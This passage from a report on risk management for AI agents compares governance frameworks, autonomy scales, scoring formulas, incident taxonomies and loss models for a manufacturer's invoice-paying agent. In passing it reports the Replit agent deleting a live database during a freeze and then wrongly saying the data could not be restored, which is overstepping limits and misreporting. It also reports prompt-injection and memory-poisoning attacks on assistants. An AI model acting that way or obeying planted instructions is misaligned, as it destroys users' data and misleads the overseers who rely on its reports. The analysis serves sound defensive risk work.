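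Governments have begun to recommend controls that depend on a good inventory, since a company cannot limit the permissions of an agent it doesn't know it has. Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia summarizes the framework's advice on bounding risk as limits on each agent's access to tools and systems, and a robust framework for identity and permissions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In May, IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies and added advice on managing changes so that small ones do not have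 outsized effects.

### The ARC framework

An inventory lists what an agent can do, and a manager still has to work out what might go wrong. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, offer a method for this step, the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. Their method starts from three kinds of element:

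- **Components** are the parts of a single agent: its language model, tools, instructions and memory.
- **Design** covers how several agents fit together, what roles and access each has, and how people monitor them.
- **Capabilities** are the things the system can do on its own. There are 13, including planning, delegating to other agents, searching the internet, making business transactions, sending official communications, running code, and managing files and data.

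Khoo and colleagues classify capabilities instead of tools because several search tools may allow the same action, while one connection to a code-sharing site may allow many. Each risk combines an element with a failure mode and a hazard. The failure modes are that the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource malfunctions. The nine hazards include data breaches, hateful content and the spread of false information. In one example, a system that can search the internet reads a malicious website, and an attacker takes control of the agent through instructions hidden there.

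The draft list has 46 such risks, each with recommended controls. An organization picks out the risks that match its system's elements and rates each from 1 to 5 for impact (minimal to catastrophic) and likelihood (very rare to very likely). It also sets a minimum score for each scale. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant", and the organization must apply controls to it.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems: Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports, and Vibe Coder, which builds simple web applications for people who cannot program.

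| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Planning, conversation, internet search | The same three, plus choosing tools, running code, and managing data and systems |
| Risks that apply | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact and likelihood | 3 and 4 | 3 and 3 |
| Relevant risks | 10 | 25 |

Researcher has ten relevant risks, which lead to 17 controls. Vibe Coder has 25 relevant risks, but the difference does not measure how much more dangerous it is, because its owner also set a lower minimum likelihood for counting a risk as relevant.

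The examples do not match the printed list. Vibe Coder has 48 applicable risks, but the list contains only 46. Two of Researcher's ten relevant risks have numbers that are not on the list, and an appendix rates two others as not relevant. Perhaps someone revised the list after the examples were written, in which case the framework's examples went out of date as a company's entries do.

The list is most helpful for naming risks, such as agents with excessive permissions and agents that make business transactions beyond their authority. A manager who worked through it would have had a good chance of foreseeing something like the false purchase order for the courier. A capability profile also stays accurate longer than a list of tools, since it doesn't change when the company switches email programs. But the capabilities are broad. "File & Data Management" covers both reading and changing data,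 so an agent that gains the power to edit bank details it could previously only read would keep the same profile.

### Which risks the ARC thresholds drop

Researcher's minimums would discard a risk rated 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, but keep one rated 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Even multiplying the ranks, which is itself misleading, would put the discarded risk first, by 15 to 12. At the manufacturer, the 1-in-500 chance each year that a criminal takes over the agent and bankrupts the company would surely rate below 4 for likelihood, so it would count as irrelevant and need no controls.

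The flaw is harmless in the Researcher example because none of the published ratings has an impact of 5, and the only risk with a likelihood of 3 has an impact of 2. It would be more harmful with an agent that can move money. An organization could correct it by adding a rule that any risk with an impact of 5 is relevant, whatever its likelihood.

The likelihood ratings seem to mix how often something happens with how well people have documented it. Khoo and colleagues give Vibe Coder a 4 out of 5 for the likelihood of deleting database tables or files, citing the Replit case, but in the same sentence they describe such failures as "relatively rare and not easily reproduced". The scale doesn't tie its scores to frequencies, so readers can't tell whether "relatively rare" means 2 or 4. For Researcher, they give hidden instructions on websites a 5 because real cases exist and an attacker needs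 no access to the system.

If the assessors had scored database deletion as a 2, it would have fallen below Vibe Coder's minimum, and the company would not have had to adopt controls such as human approval for destructive changes. Defining each band by a number of events per year would remove the ambiguity, but the assessors would still have to estimate the frequency. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has evaluated the framework empirically and that combinations of capabilities may create risks that remain after the controls are in place.

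### Five roles for the user

Autonomy levels reduce the description of an agent to one grade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role. For an agent that handles supplier invoices, the levels might look like this.

| Level | User's role | Work on invoices |
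|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A clerk processes the invoices and asks the agent for help, such as finding an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the work, and the clerk can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the clerk for advice; the clerk can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the clerk only when it is stuck or a payment meets a set condition |
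| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision while the clerk watches |

The manufacturer's agent, which releases payments without anyone's approval, is at level 5. Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run all day unsupervised. Like IMDA, Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do, which they call agency.

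In this scheme, the user can be another AI agent. A sub-agent at level 1 may take all its orders from a main agent at level 5, with no human involved in either agent's decisions. An inventory that lists only the sub-agent's level would make it look closely supervised by a human, so the record should also name the nearest human in the chain of command.

Different scales use the same words for different levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one by Morris and colleagues from 2023 that names the AI's role instead of the user's. A "consultant" is at level 2 on that scale and level 3 on Feng's, while a "collaborator" is at level 3 on that scale and level 2 on Feng's. IMDA uses only four degrees of human involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is unrelated to GovTech's ARC, adopts Feng's five levels. A register entry of "autonomy: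 3" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

An autonomy level also describes how an agent is designed to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. MDDI warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. A clerk who has approved hundreds of correct payments may stop reading them, and the agent would then be officially at level 4 but in practice close to level 5. IMDA's revised framework suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A clerk who approves each payment in three seconds is probably not checking the order.

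### Likelihood, impact or time to detection?

Rozen treats autonomy as part of likelihood, which makes sense when a person checks actions before they happen. But human involvement can also limit the size of a loss or help staff find it sooner. The manufacturer's entry for wrong prices assumes 24 errors a year. Each costs $500 a month until someone finds it, which takes three months on average. The company could involve a clerk in several ways, and the effects assumed here for each are invented but plausible.

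| Human involvement | What it changes | Yearly exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24 × $500 × 3 = $36,000 |
| A clerk approves each new price and catches half the errors | Likelihood | 12 × $500 × 3 = $18,000 |
| A clerk approves payments to a supplier beyond a monthly limit, which halves the average loss | Impact | 24 × $250 × 3 = $18,000 |
| A clerk reviews all changes daily and finds every error within a day | Time to detection | 24 × $500 × 1/30 = $400 |

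On Feng's scale, the clerk is an approver whether approving prices or large payments, so both agents would be at level 4, although the approvals work differently. The daily review removes about 99% of the exposure, but the agent would stay at level 5 because it still acts without asking.

The order changes for a fraudulent email. A review at the end of the day may come too late to recover money the agent has paid to a criminal, so approval beforehand is much more useful. The same agent at the same autonomy level can therefore be well controlled for one entry and badly controlled for another. A single grade cannot represent all three effects. Each entry would be more informative if it specified who checks the agent's work, whether they do so before or after it acts, and how soon.

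### Scores that include autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj combine autonomy with impact and tools in a score that determines how strictly a company must test an agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the largest potential harm, scored from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, scored from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes. The highest possible overall score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in Tier 1, the strictest, and those below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

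The manufacturer's agent might have an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 5. It reads an outside mailbox and an internal database, edits supplier records and releases payments, so T is 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 9. Its score is 24 + 3.6 = 27.6, just inside Tier 2. Permission to create purchase orders would add 2.5 to T and raise the score to 28.6, which puts the agent in Tier 1. The higher tier seems right, since this permission led to the courier's false order. But five more tools that only read internal data would raise the score by the same amount.

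In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scoring, tools contribute at most 8 points, so they cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3 without points from impact and autonomy. Adding tools can still move an agent across a tier boundary if it is already close to one. Their argument therefore shows something narrower than what they say they prove, which is that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier.

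The formula also counts autonomy twice. An impact of 10 is defined as the agent being able to write to a system such as a trading system without human confirmation. If the company required a person to approve each trade, A would fall from 5 to 1. Impact would also fall from 10 to 5, the scale's rating for an agent that makes recommendations to a person, which is in effect what this agent would be doing. This one change would therefore cut I × A from 50 to 5.

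Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action just before an agent takes it, instead of scoring the agent once. An AI model rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility, and a person can correct the ratings. If the action has several contexts, each dimension's score is a weighted average across them. The overall score, gamma, is then:

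γ = 100 × (sum of each dimension's weight × its score) ÷ (sum of the weights)

With the paper's sample thresholds, the system approves an action with a gamma below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and sends anything higher to a person. In the worked example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal details to open an account on an untrusted website. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility, and its gamma is 58. The agent therefore asks the user to confirm the email address and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form.

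Scoring individual actions suits agents well, because a payment of $20 and a change of bank details need different treatment. But an average can hide one very bad rating. If the manufacturer's agent is about to change a supplier's bank details, the action might score 1.0 for reversibility, the worst possible, and 0.1 on each of the other four dimensions. With equal weights, gamma is 28, and the system approves the change because the sample thresholds use only gamma. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate the variance of the ratings, and advise reviewing the outliers when gamma is low but the variance is high. The variance here is 0.13, about half its maximum, so following that advice would lead to a review of the reversibility rating.

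AURA also reuses a stored score when an action exactly matches an earlier one. This saves time but can reintroduce the problem of outdated entries. For example, a score from March may not suit the model that the vendor installed in April. If a user consistently approves a kind of sign-up, the agent can later complete low-risk ones without asking. Consistent approval might mean that the agent is reliable or that the user has stopped paying attention.

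### Permission for each action

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) separates the risk score from the autonomy level. An organization rates likelihood and consequence on whatever scales it already uses, but "a risk score does not mechanically determine" how independent the agent may be. People decide that, and they need evidence that the controls work, permission under the law and the organization's own policies, and someone accountable who accepts the remaining risk.

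The outcome is an "operating envelope" that lists what the agent may do, with which accounts and tools, up to what limits, for how long, and when it must stop and ask. The envelope is summarized by a level: assist (0), recommend (1), act with approval (2), act within set bounds (3), or coordinate broader tasks under supervision (4). The envelope takes precedence over the level, and Cuneo and colleagues say the level is not a measure of risk.

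One reason not to tie an agent's autonomy directly to a score like R is that autonomy is already an input to the score. If a high score forced a company to reduce an agent's autonomy, the score would fall, and the lower score would seem to justify restoring it. However, a decision that rests on judgment is open to pressure from impatient managers, which an automatic rule would prevent. Cuneo and colleagues require a written record of the evidence and the decision, which helps outsiders challenge a bad decision. They have not tested whether their method improves decisions, and their only example is a fictional bank.

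In that example, an assistant explains customers' bills and pays them. It can read account data freely, but the customer must approve the exact payee and amount of each payment. If the payee changes after approval, the bank's systems must reject the payment. When the bank adds a new source of bills, it repeats the tests for hidden instructions, privacy and the supplier, but can keep its evidence about payment approvals if that part of the system has not changed. The bank can narrow the assistant's permissions at once if something looks wrong, but needs a new decision to widen them.

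The manufacturer could write a similar envelope for its accounts-payable agent.

| Action | Level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and delivery notes | 0 | None |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | A clerk telephones the supplier first |
| Release a payment of up to $5,000 | 3 | The agent must ask if it has filed a return slip |
| Release a larger payment | 2 | A clerk approves each one |
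| Create a purchase order | Not allowed | Only a buyer may do this |

Each row gives information that a single grade for the agent would not. The entry for the fraudulent email depends on the row for bank details, and the entry for returned goods depends on the row for small payments. If the company raises the $5,000 limit, the manager has to reopen the entries about payments but not the one about bank details. A new model version requires more work, because the tests behind every row in which the agent acts may no longer be valid.

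## Incident taxonomies as a source of likelihoods

An operating envelope helps the manufacturer's manager see which entries to reopen after a change, but it doesn't supply their likelihoods. The company has few failures of its own to count, so the manager might look at other companies' failures. Several organizations now classify the ways AI agents fail, and others collect incident reports.

### Lists, reports and rates

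The likelihood cell in a risk register requires a rate, which is the number of failures per unit of use, such as per 10,000 invoices. A taxonomy lists the kinds of failure that can happen, and an incident database records failures that somebody noticed and reported. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) mentions an MIT repository of more than 1,700 AI risks and a tracker that covers more than 1,400 incidents. A manager could search the repository for risks missing from the register and the tracker for examples of what goes wrong. But calculating a rate also requires the number of times people used AI without an incident, which a list of incidents doesn't include.

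The rate also has to come from similar use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) comes with records of 10,796 runs of a research agent from the chipmaker NVIDIA, so the number of runs is known exactly. But the researchers attacked the agent in all but 400 of those runs. Such data can show how often attacks succeed, but not how often they happen in real use. If 5% of attacks on the manufacturer's agent succeeded, the expected number of successes would be 0.2 a year with four attacks a year and two with 40.

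### Five schemes for agent failures

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Most items on the list are things an attacker can exploit, such as an agent's goal, tools or memory, but it also includes cascading failures and rogue agents. Developers can use the list as a checklist, but it gives no frequencies, so an item's place in the top ten is not a likelihood.

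Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those already known in other AI systems. It also describes an experiment in which researchers used an email to plant a malicious instruction in an assistant's memory. The attack worked 40% of the time, and more than 80% after they told the assistant to check its memory before replying. A company whose assistant has different instructions therefore cannot safely copy either figure into its risk register.

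The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the US agencies CISA and NSA, sorts risks into five categories: privilege (excessive access), design and configuration (mistakes in setting up a system), behavior (what the agent does), structure (the connections between agents and other components), and accountability (the difficulty of tracing a decision). The categories help a company divide up the work, since the staff who manage access rarely test behavior.

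*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from a company that audits AI systems, lists 70 kinds of risk in 10 categories, one of which is for agents. It separates each risk from its mechanisms, the ways in which the risk shows up. For example, leaking personal data is one risk, but a model may do it by repeating data from its training or by revealing something another user has just typed. An auditor has to test these separately.

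*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into features of the system, such as its training data; features of the context, such as a malicious instruction on a website; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misreading a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about its tools. Public reports usually lack this material because it is sensitive.

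| Scheme | What it sorts | Use in a register |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Mainly security weaknesses | Checking for missing entries |
| Microsoft | Failures of safety and security, new and old | Finding entries that older AI systems didn't need |
| Cyber agencies | Sources of risk | Assigning owners |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Risks and their mechanisms | Planning tests |
| Ezell and colleagues | Causes of an incident | Correcting an entry after a failure |

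### How well older frameworks cover agents

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with 18 laws, standards and taxonomies. Twelve closely matched their bias and fairness category, but only five closely matched their agentic AI category. The EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework matched it more weakly, and the other eleven did not match it at all. The researchers explain that legislators and standards bodies take years to agree on a text, whereas agents came into use in about eighteen months. A company that checks its agents only against the AI Act or the management standard ISO 42001 will therefore miss some of their risks.

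The comparison somewhat overstates the problem. Four of the 18 are engineering standards on single subjects, such as privacy or explanation, and have no particular reason to cover agents. The comparison also shows no match for agents in MIT's taxonomy, although that taxonomy has a category for multi-agent risks. The category's definition includes cascading failures, as does the multi-agent group in the Eticas scheme.

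Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that naming a risk is easier than testing for it, and they grade one example using published results on how often an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses it had been given. The model never revealed them when simply asked, but it did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of such a disclosure and 84% of the time after seeing three. The worst result sets the grade, which is E, the lowest.

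That suits an auditor looking for weaknesses, but a risk manager cannot enter 84% as a likelihood. If one conversation in 10,000 contained three such examples, and no other conversation led to a leak, the leak rate would be 0.84 per 10,000 conversations. The test provides the 84%, but the risk manager's company has to use its own records to find how often such conversations occur. The example also provides little evidence about agents, because Eticas has run its full method only on privacy and bias. Eticas keeps most of its test designs and thresholds private, so outsiders cannot repeat its grading for other risks.

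### One incident under two schemes

The scheme a database uses to sort its incidents affects the counts. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines the 24 kinds of risk in MIT's taxonomy. Here is how the Eticas and MIT schemes might classify the incident in which the Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze.

| Part of the incident | Eticas | MIT |
|---|---|---|
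| The agent deleted the data | Agentic AI: autonomous actions and tool use | Lack of capability or robustness, if it misunderstood the freeze; AI pursuing its own goals, if it understood and went ahead |
| It said that nobody could restore the data | Reliability: output integrity | False or misleading information |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the Replit deletion. Under the Eticas scheme it is clearly an agent failure, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues mention an agent with deletion access that interprets an instruction too broadly. MIT's only category specifically for agents covers interactions between several agents, but Replit's agent was working alone. A manager looking for agent incidents in a database sorted by MIT's scheme could therefore miss the deletion, or find it grouped with errors by medical software and chatbots.

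An outside observer can see what the agent did, which determines the Eticas category, but choosing between MIT's categories depends on why the agent did it, so two people reading the same news story could reasonably choose differently. The logs that Ezell and colleagues want would help. But even a full record of the agent's reasoning might not show which category applies, because an agent can give a poor account of its own reasons.

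### Why counts do not become rates

Suppose the manager finds a database that uses a suitable scheme and lists 20 cases last year in which a fraudulent email led an invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details. The rate would be:

rate = reported incidents ÷ (share of incidents reported × number of invoices)

The manager knows only the 20. Suppose agents everywhere handled between 10 million and 1 billion invoices, and companies reported between 1% and 50% of such incidents.

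| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share reported | 1% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 2,000 | 40 |
| Invoices handled | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25 million |
| Expected incidents a year at the manufacturer | 2.4 | 0.0005 |
| Exposure at $150,000 each | $360,000 | about $70 |

The company could use the same 20 reports to justify putting this entry at the top of its register or leaving it out. The manager's estimate of 0.2, based on human clerks, falls within the range, but almost any other guess would too.

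Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the database lists 40 cases next year, double this year's count, and agents handle four times as many invoices, the rate per invoice will have halved, assuming that companies report the same share of cases. A new law that requires reporting could raise the count without any change in the agents.

Reported cases also differ from unreported ones. The public learned of the Replit deletion because a customer described it online. A company that loses money to its own agent has little reason to tell anyone, and may not want its insurers or customers to know. Incident databases are therefore likely to overrepresent failures that are dramatic or visible to outsiders. A manager who relied on a database's average loss and incident count would probably overstate the impact of an ordinary failure and understate how often such failures happen.

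Some incidents are missing because nobody has found them yet. Anthropic learned in August of a break-in that had happened in January. If every incident took six months to discover, a count made on December 31 would include only those from the first half of the year, and the second half would look safe. Insurers face the same delay with claims and estimate the missing ones from past patterns, but agents have too short a history for such estimates to be reliable.

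Airlines have better figures because they have to report accidents and count their flights, so safety agencies can publish accidents per million departures. Companies that run agents could do something similar. If 50 manufacturers each processed 12,000 invoices a year and pooled their records, a year without a successful fraud in those 600,000 invoices would give an upper bound of about 1 in 200,000 by the rule of three. That is 0.06 frauds a year at each company, well below the manager's 0.2. The bound would hold only if the companies used similar agents, faced similar criminals and found every fraud. If they all used the same model, a new trick could still work on all 50 in the same week.

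Incident reports of the kind Ezell and colleagues propose would make a shared pool of incident data more useful, because member companies could see whether a failure came from the model, its instructions or a tool that only one company uses. To calculate a failure rate, each member would also have to report how many invoices its agent handled, including in months without failures.

### Waiting for a case

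Catalogues list thousands of risks, so a company may decide to keep only those that a published study or a real case supports. This keeps the register short, gives each entry some evidence, and makes it harder for one person to fill the list with speculative risks.

But the rule counts a lack of cases as evidence of safety. Suppose 100 companies run similar payment agents, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a theft that bankrupts it. The chance that none of them suffers one in a given year is 0.999^100, or about 90%. The rule would probably leave the theft out of every register, although companies need a control against a loss that large before the first case. Allowing studies as well as cases helps only if a researcher has thought of the risk and found a way to test it. A register for OpenAI's hacking tests, written under this rule in June 2026, would probably have had no entry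 for hundreds of isolated agents joining an attack on another company.

The Eticas taxonomy follows a milder version of the rule. Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish a risk only when it has a stable definition, matches in other frameworks and a list of mechanisms. They still class 38 of the 70 risks as "emerging" and leave them out of the public version. One of the omitted categories covers automation bias, so a manager who relied on the public list could overlook the risk that a clerk approves payments without reading them.

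The manufacturer could admit an entry to the register if someone can trace a path from a permission the agent has to a loss that matters, and use evidence only to grade the entry. The theft qualifies because the agent can release payments, and its evidence grade would be "weak". This test would exclude many far-fetched scenarios, such as an agent emptying a bank account when it can only read invoices.

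### Asking 272 experts

When there are no cases to count, a company can ask experts. The largest recent attempt to do this is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding, without letting senior or talkative people dominate. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. About 79% completed all three.

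The experts considered MIT's 24 risks and rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

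Under the first assumption, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks ranked below these, although 109 of the experts said they knew about them. With precautions, the experts on average gave multi-agent risks a chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%.

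The experts' comments suggest they didn't all have the same thing in mind. One feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off. Another called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk, because they worsen risks such as cyberattacks. If the second expert is right, the figures for other categories already include some of the danger from agents, and the ranking understates that danger. In its press release, MIT Sloan warns against combining the percentages for different risks because the categories overlap.

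Saeri and colleagues asked experts who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. They counted the answers to a question as consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority were on the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the questions where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers did not apply this test to severity, because the experts had given distributions instead of single ratings, but they report that the experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe.

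The published intervals can hide this disagreement. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 28%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion. If half of 84 experts said 0% and the other half said 40%, the average would be 20% and its interval about 16% to 24%, even though no expert gave an estimate in that interval.

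MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart of the results loses more information. It reduces each distribution to an average severity from 1 to 5 and a combined chance of the top three levels. In its worked example, a risk has a 5% chance of catastrophe, an average severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of at least substantial harm. A second risk with a 45% chance of minor harm, a 55% chance of substantial harm and no chance of anything worse would have the same average severity and a higher likelihood, 55%. The chart would make the second risk look slightly worse, although only the first could kill a million people. As with risk matrices, the problem comes from doing arithmetic on ranks.

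Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consists of AI risk specialists rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. The survey ended before the agent incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

The study's percentages would not belong in the manufacturer's register even if they were accurate, because they cover harm anywhere in the world over five years, and the company needs the chance of a loss to itself in one year. On the study's financial scale, a $150,000 fraud is "minor", and a $15 million theft that bankrupts the company is only "substantial". The company could still use the study's method by asking its accountants, IT staff and vendor to estimate the number of frauds per 12,000 invoices, exchange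 reasons anonymously and estimate again. These estimates would still be opinions, but they would be in the right unit, and their spread would give the manager a range to enter.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers have more reason than most businesses to estimate losses accurately, because they lose money when their estimates are wrong. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

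These exclusions show caution, but an insurer might be able to estimate the average loss and still refuse cover because the losses could all happen at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. This is the manufacturer's shared-model problem on a larger scale. Insurers may also exclude a risk from general policies to charge for it separately.

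In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well a system works, then covers the risk that it gets worse. This approach doesn't need an incident rate across all companies, but it depends on a test that resembles the system's real work.

The manufacturer could use a quote for such a policy as evidence of the likelihood. Suppose an insurer charges $20,000 a year for cover against agent fraud and expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims. The implied expected loss is $12,000 a year. If each fraud costs $150,000, the likelihood is .08 a year, less than half the manager's .2. But the insurer may have copied a competitor's price, or added a large margin because it had no data. The manager should ask the insurer how many similar agents it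 has covered, for how long, and how many claims it has paid.

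## Scenario models and hard limits behind a register entry

A register's likelihood cell is too small to hold an insurer's answers about its claims, the manufacturer's test results, or the reasons to doubt those results. An entry can stay short if it summarizes a fuller analysis that the company keeps elsewhere, but it is then only as good as that analysis.

### The record behind the row

Quinn and colleagues recommend keeping a risk detail record for details that are too long for the register. Their sample form has spaces for the threat source and its motives, secondary effects, dependencies, where the information came from, and a follow-up date. It also records the likelihood, impact and exposure before controls, the levels the manager expects afterward, and the levels measured once the controls are in place.

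The manufacturer's manager expected the clerk's phone call to cut the likelihood of fraud from .2 to .05. Without a measurement, the register would still show .05 even if the clerk stopped calling. Frauds are too rare for a single year's count to test that estimate, but the company can count how often the clerk called about a change of bank details before the first payment.

Such a count is a key risk indicator, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines as a measurement that provides indirect evidence for risk. Quinn and colleagues advise setting a threshold for each indicator and reassessing the risk when the indicator crosses it. Suppose a clerk finds about two wrong supplier records a month. If errors arise at random at that rate, the clerk would find six or more in only about one month in 60, so six is a reasonable threshold. If the agent's error rate tripled,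 the count would reach six in more than half of months.

An indicator can also fall because less is being checked. A clerk who compares only half the records will find about half the errors, and the agent will seem to have improved. The company should therefore also track how many records the clerk compares.

### An event tree for the payee check

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a control might stop it. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that outcome. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, malicious code has about a 14.6% chance of getting past several defenses. The data it would steal are worth $1.4 million, so the exposure is about $205,000.

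Suppose the two wrong records a month contain wrong bank details instead of wrong prices. Before each payment, a second AI system checks that the account belongs to the supplier. In tests it misses 5% of wrong accounts, and each miss costs the manufacturer $40,000.

| | Check misses 5% | Check misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong records a year | 24 | 24 |
| Caught before payment | 22.8 | 12 |
| Paid into the wrong account | 1.2 | 12 |
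| Loss a year | $48,000 | $480,000 |

The right-hand column could be the correct one if the checker runs on the same model as the agent. An invoice layout that confuses the agent may then also confuse the checker, which is a common cause like the flaw shared by the ten agents. The tests might not reveal this if staff planted the wrong accounts themselves, because the 5% would then be the miss rate for mistakes people invented, and the tree needs the miss rate for mistakes the agent makes.

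A reader who sees only $48,000 in an exposure cell can't tell that the figure depends on this one assumption. The tree makes the assumption easy to find and also helps the company compare controls. An ordinary script that misses 10% of wrong accounts, whatever the cause of the error, performs worse in tests than the AI checker. But it would leave a loss of $96,000 a year, a fifth of what the AI checker would leave if it shared the agent's blind spots.

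### Working backward with a fault tree

A fault tree starts from the loss and traces its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. For the manufacturer, the loss is a payment into the wrong account, and an OR gate leads to two routes:

- the agent saves wrong bank details (24 a year) AND the payee check misses them (5%), for 1.2 payments a year;
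- a fraudulent email leads the agent to change the details (.2 a year) AND the clerk's call fails to expose the fraud (25%), for .05 payments a year.

The agent's own mistakes therefore account for 96% of the wrong payments. The manager can also use the tree to check whether the causes under each AND gate are really separate. The clerk telephones the supplier on a number already on file, but the original entry didn't consider that the agent can edit supplier records. A fraudster could send one email to change the telephone number and a later one to change the bank details. The clerk would then call the fraudster, who would confirm the change. If criminals learned this trick, the likelihood after the control would be close to .2 instead of .05.

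Trees work best when each event either happens or doesn't. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, warns that trees may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, where many events interact and few have yes-or-no outcomes. The manufacturer's payment process suits a tree better, because a payment either goes to the right account or doesn't.

### Simulating a year of losses

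Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a cybersecurity method that splits a risk into how often a threat acts, how likely it is to succeed, and how much each success costs. The analyst gives each factor a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times.

The result is a range of possible losses. With a miss rate of 5% and errors that arise at random, the manufacturer would lose nothing to wrong accounts in about 30% of years and at least $120,000 in about 12%. A finance director deciding how much cash to hold needs those figures more than the average annual loss of $48,000.

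An exposure range can understate uncertainty if it varies only the loss, though. Quinn and colleagues describe a payroll system with a 50% to 70% chance of attack and a likely loss between $1.7 million and $2.4 million. Their exposure range of $1.02 million to $1.44 million holds the likelihood at 60%. Varying both gives $0.85 million to $1.68 million, a range about twice as wide.

Simulations can also go wrong by treating related factors as independent. Suppose the manager thinks the payee check is equally likely to miss 5% or 50% of wrong records. The expected loss is $264,000. If the simulation draws a new miss rate for every wrong record, losses of $480,000 or more appear in about 4% of years. But the miss rate depends on whether the check has the same weaknesses as the agent, which doesn't change from record to record, so the simulation should draw one rate for the whole year. Losses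 that large then appear in about 27% of years.

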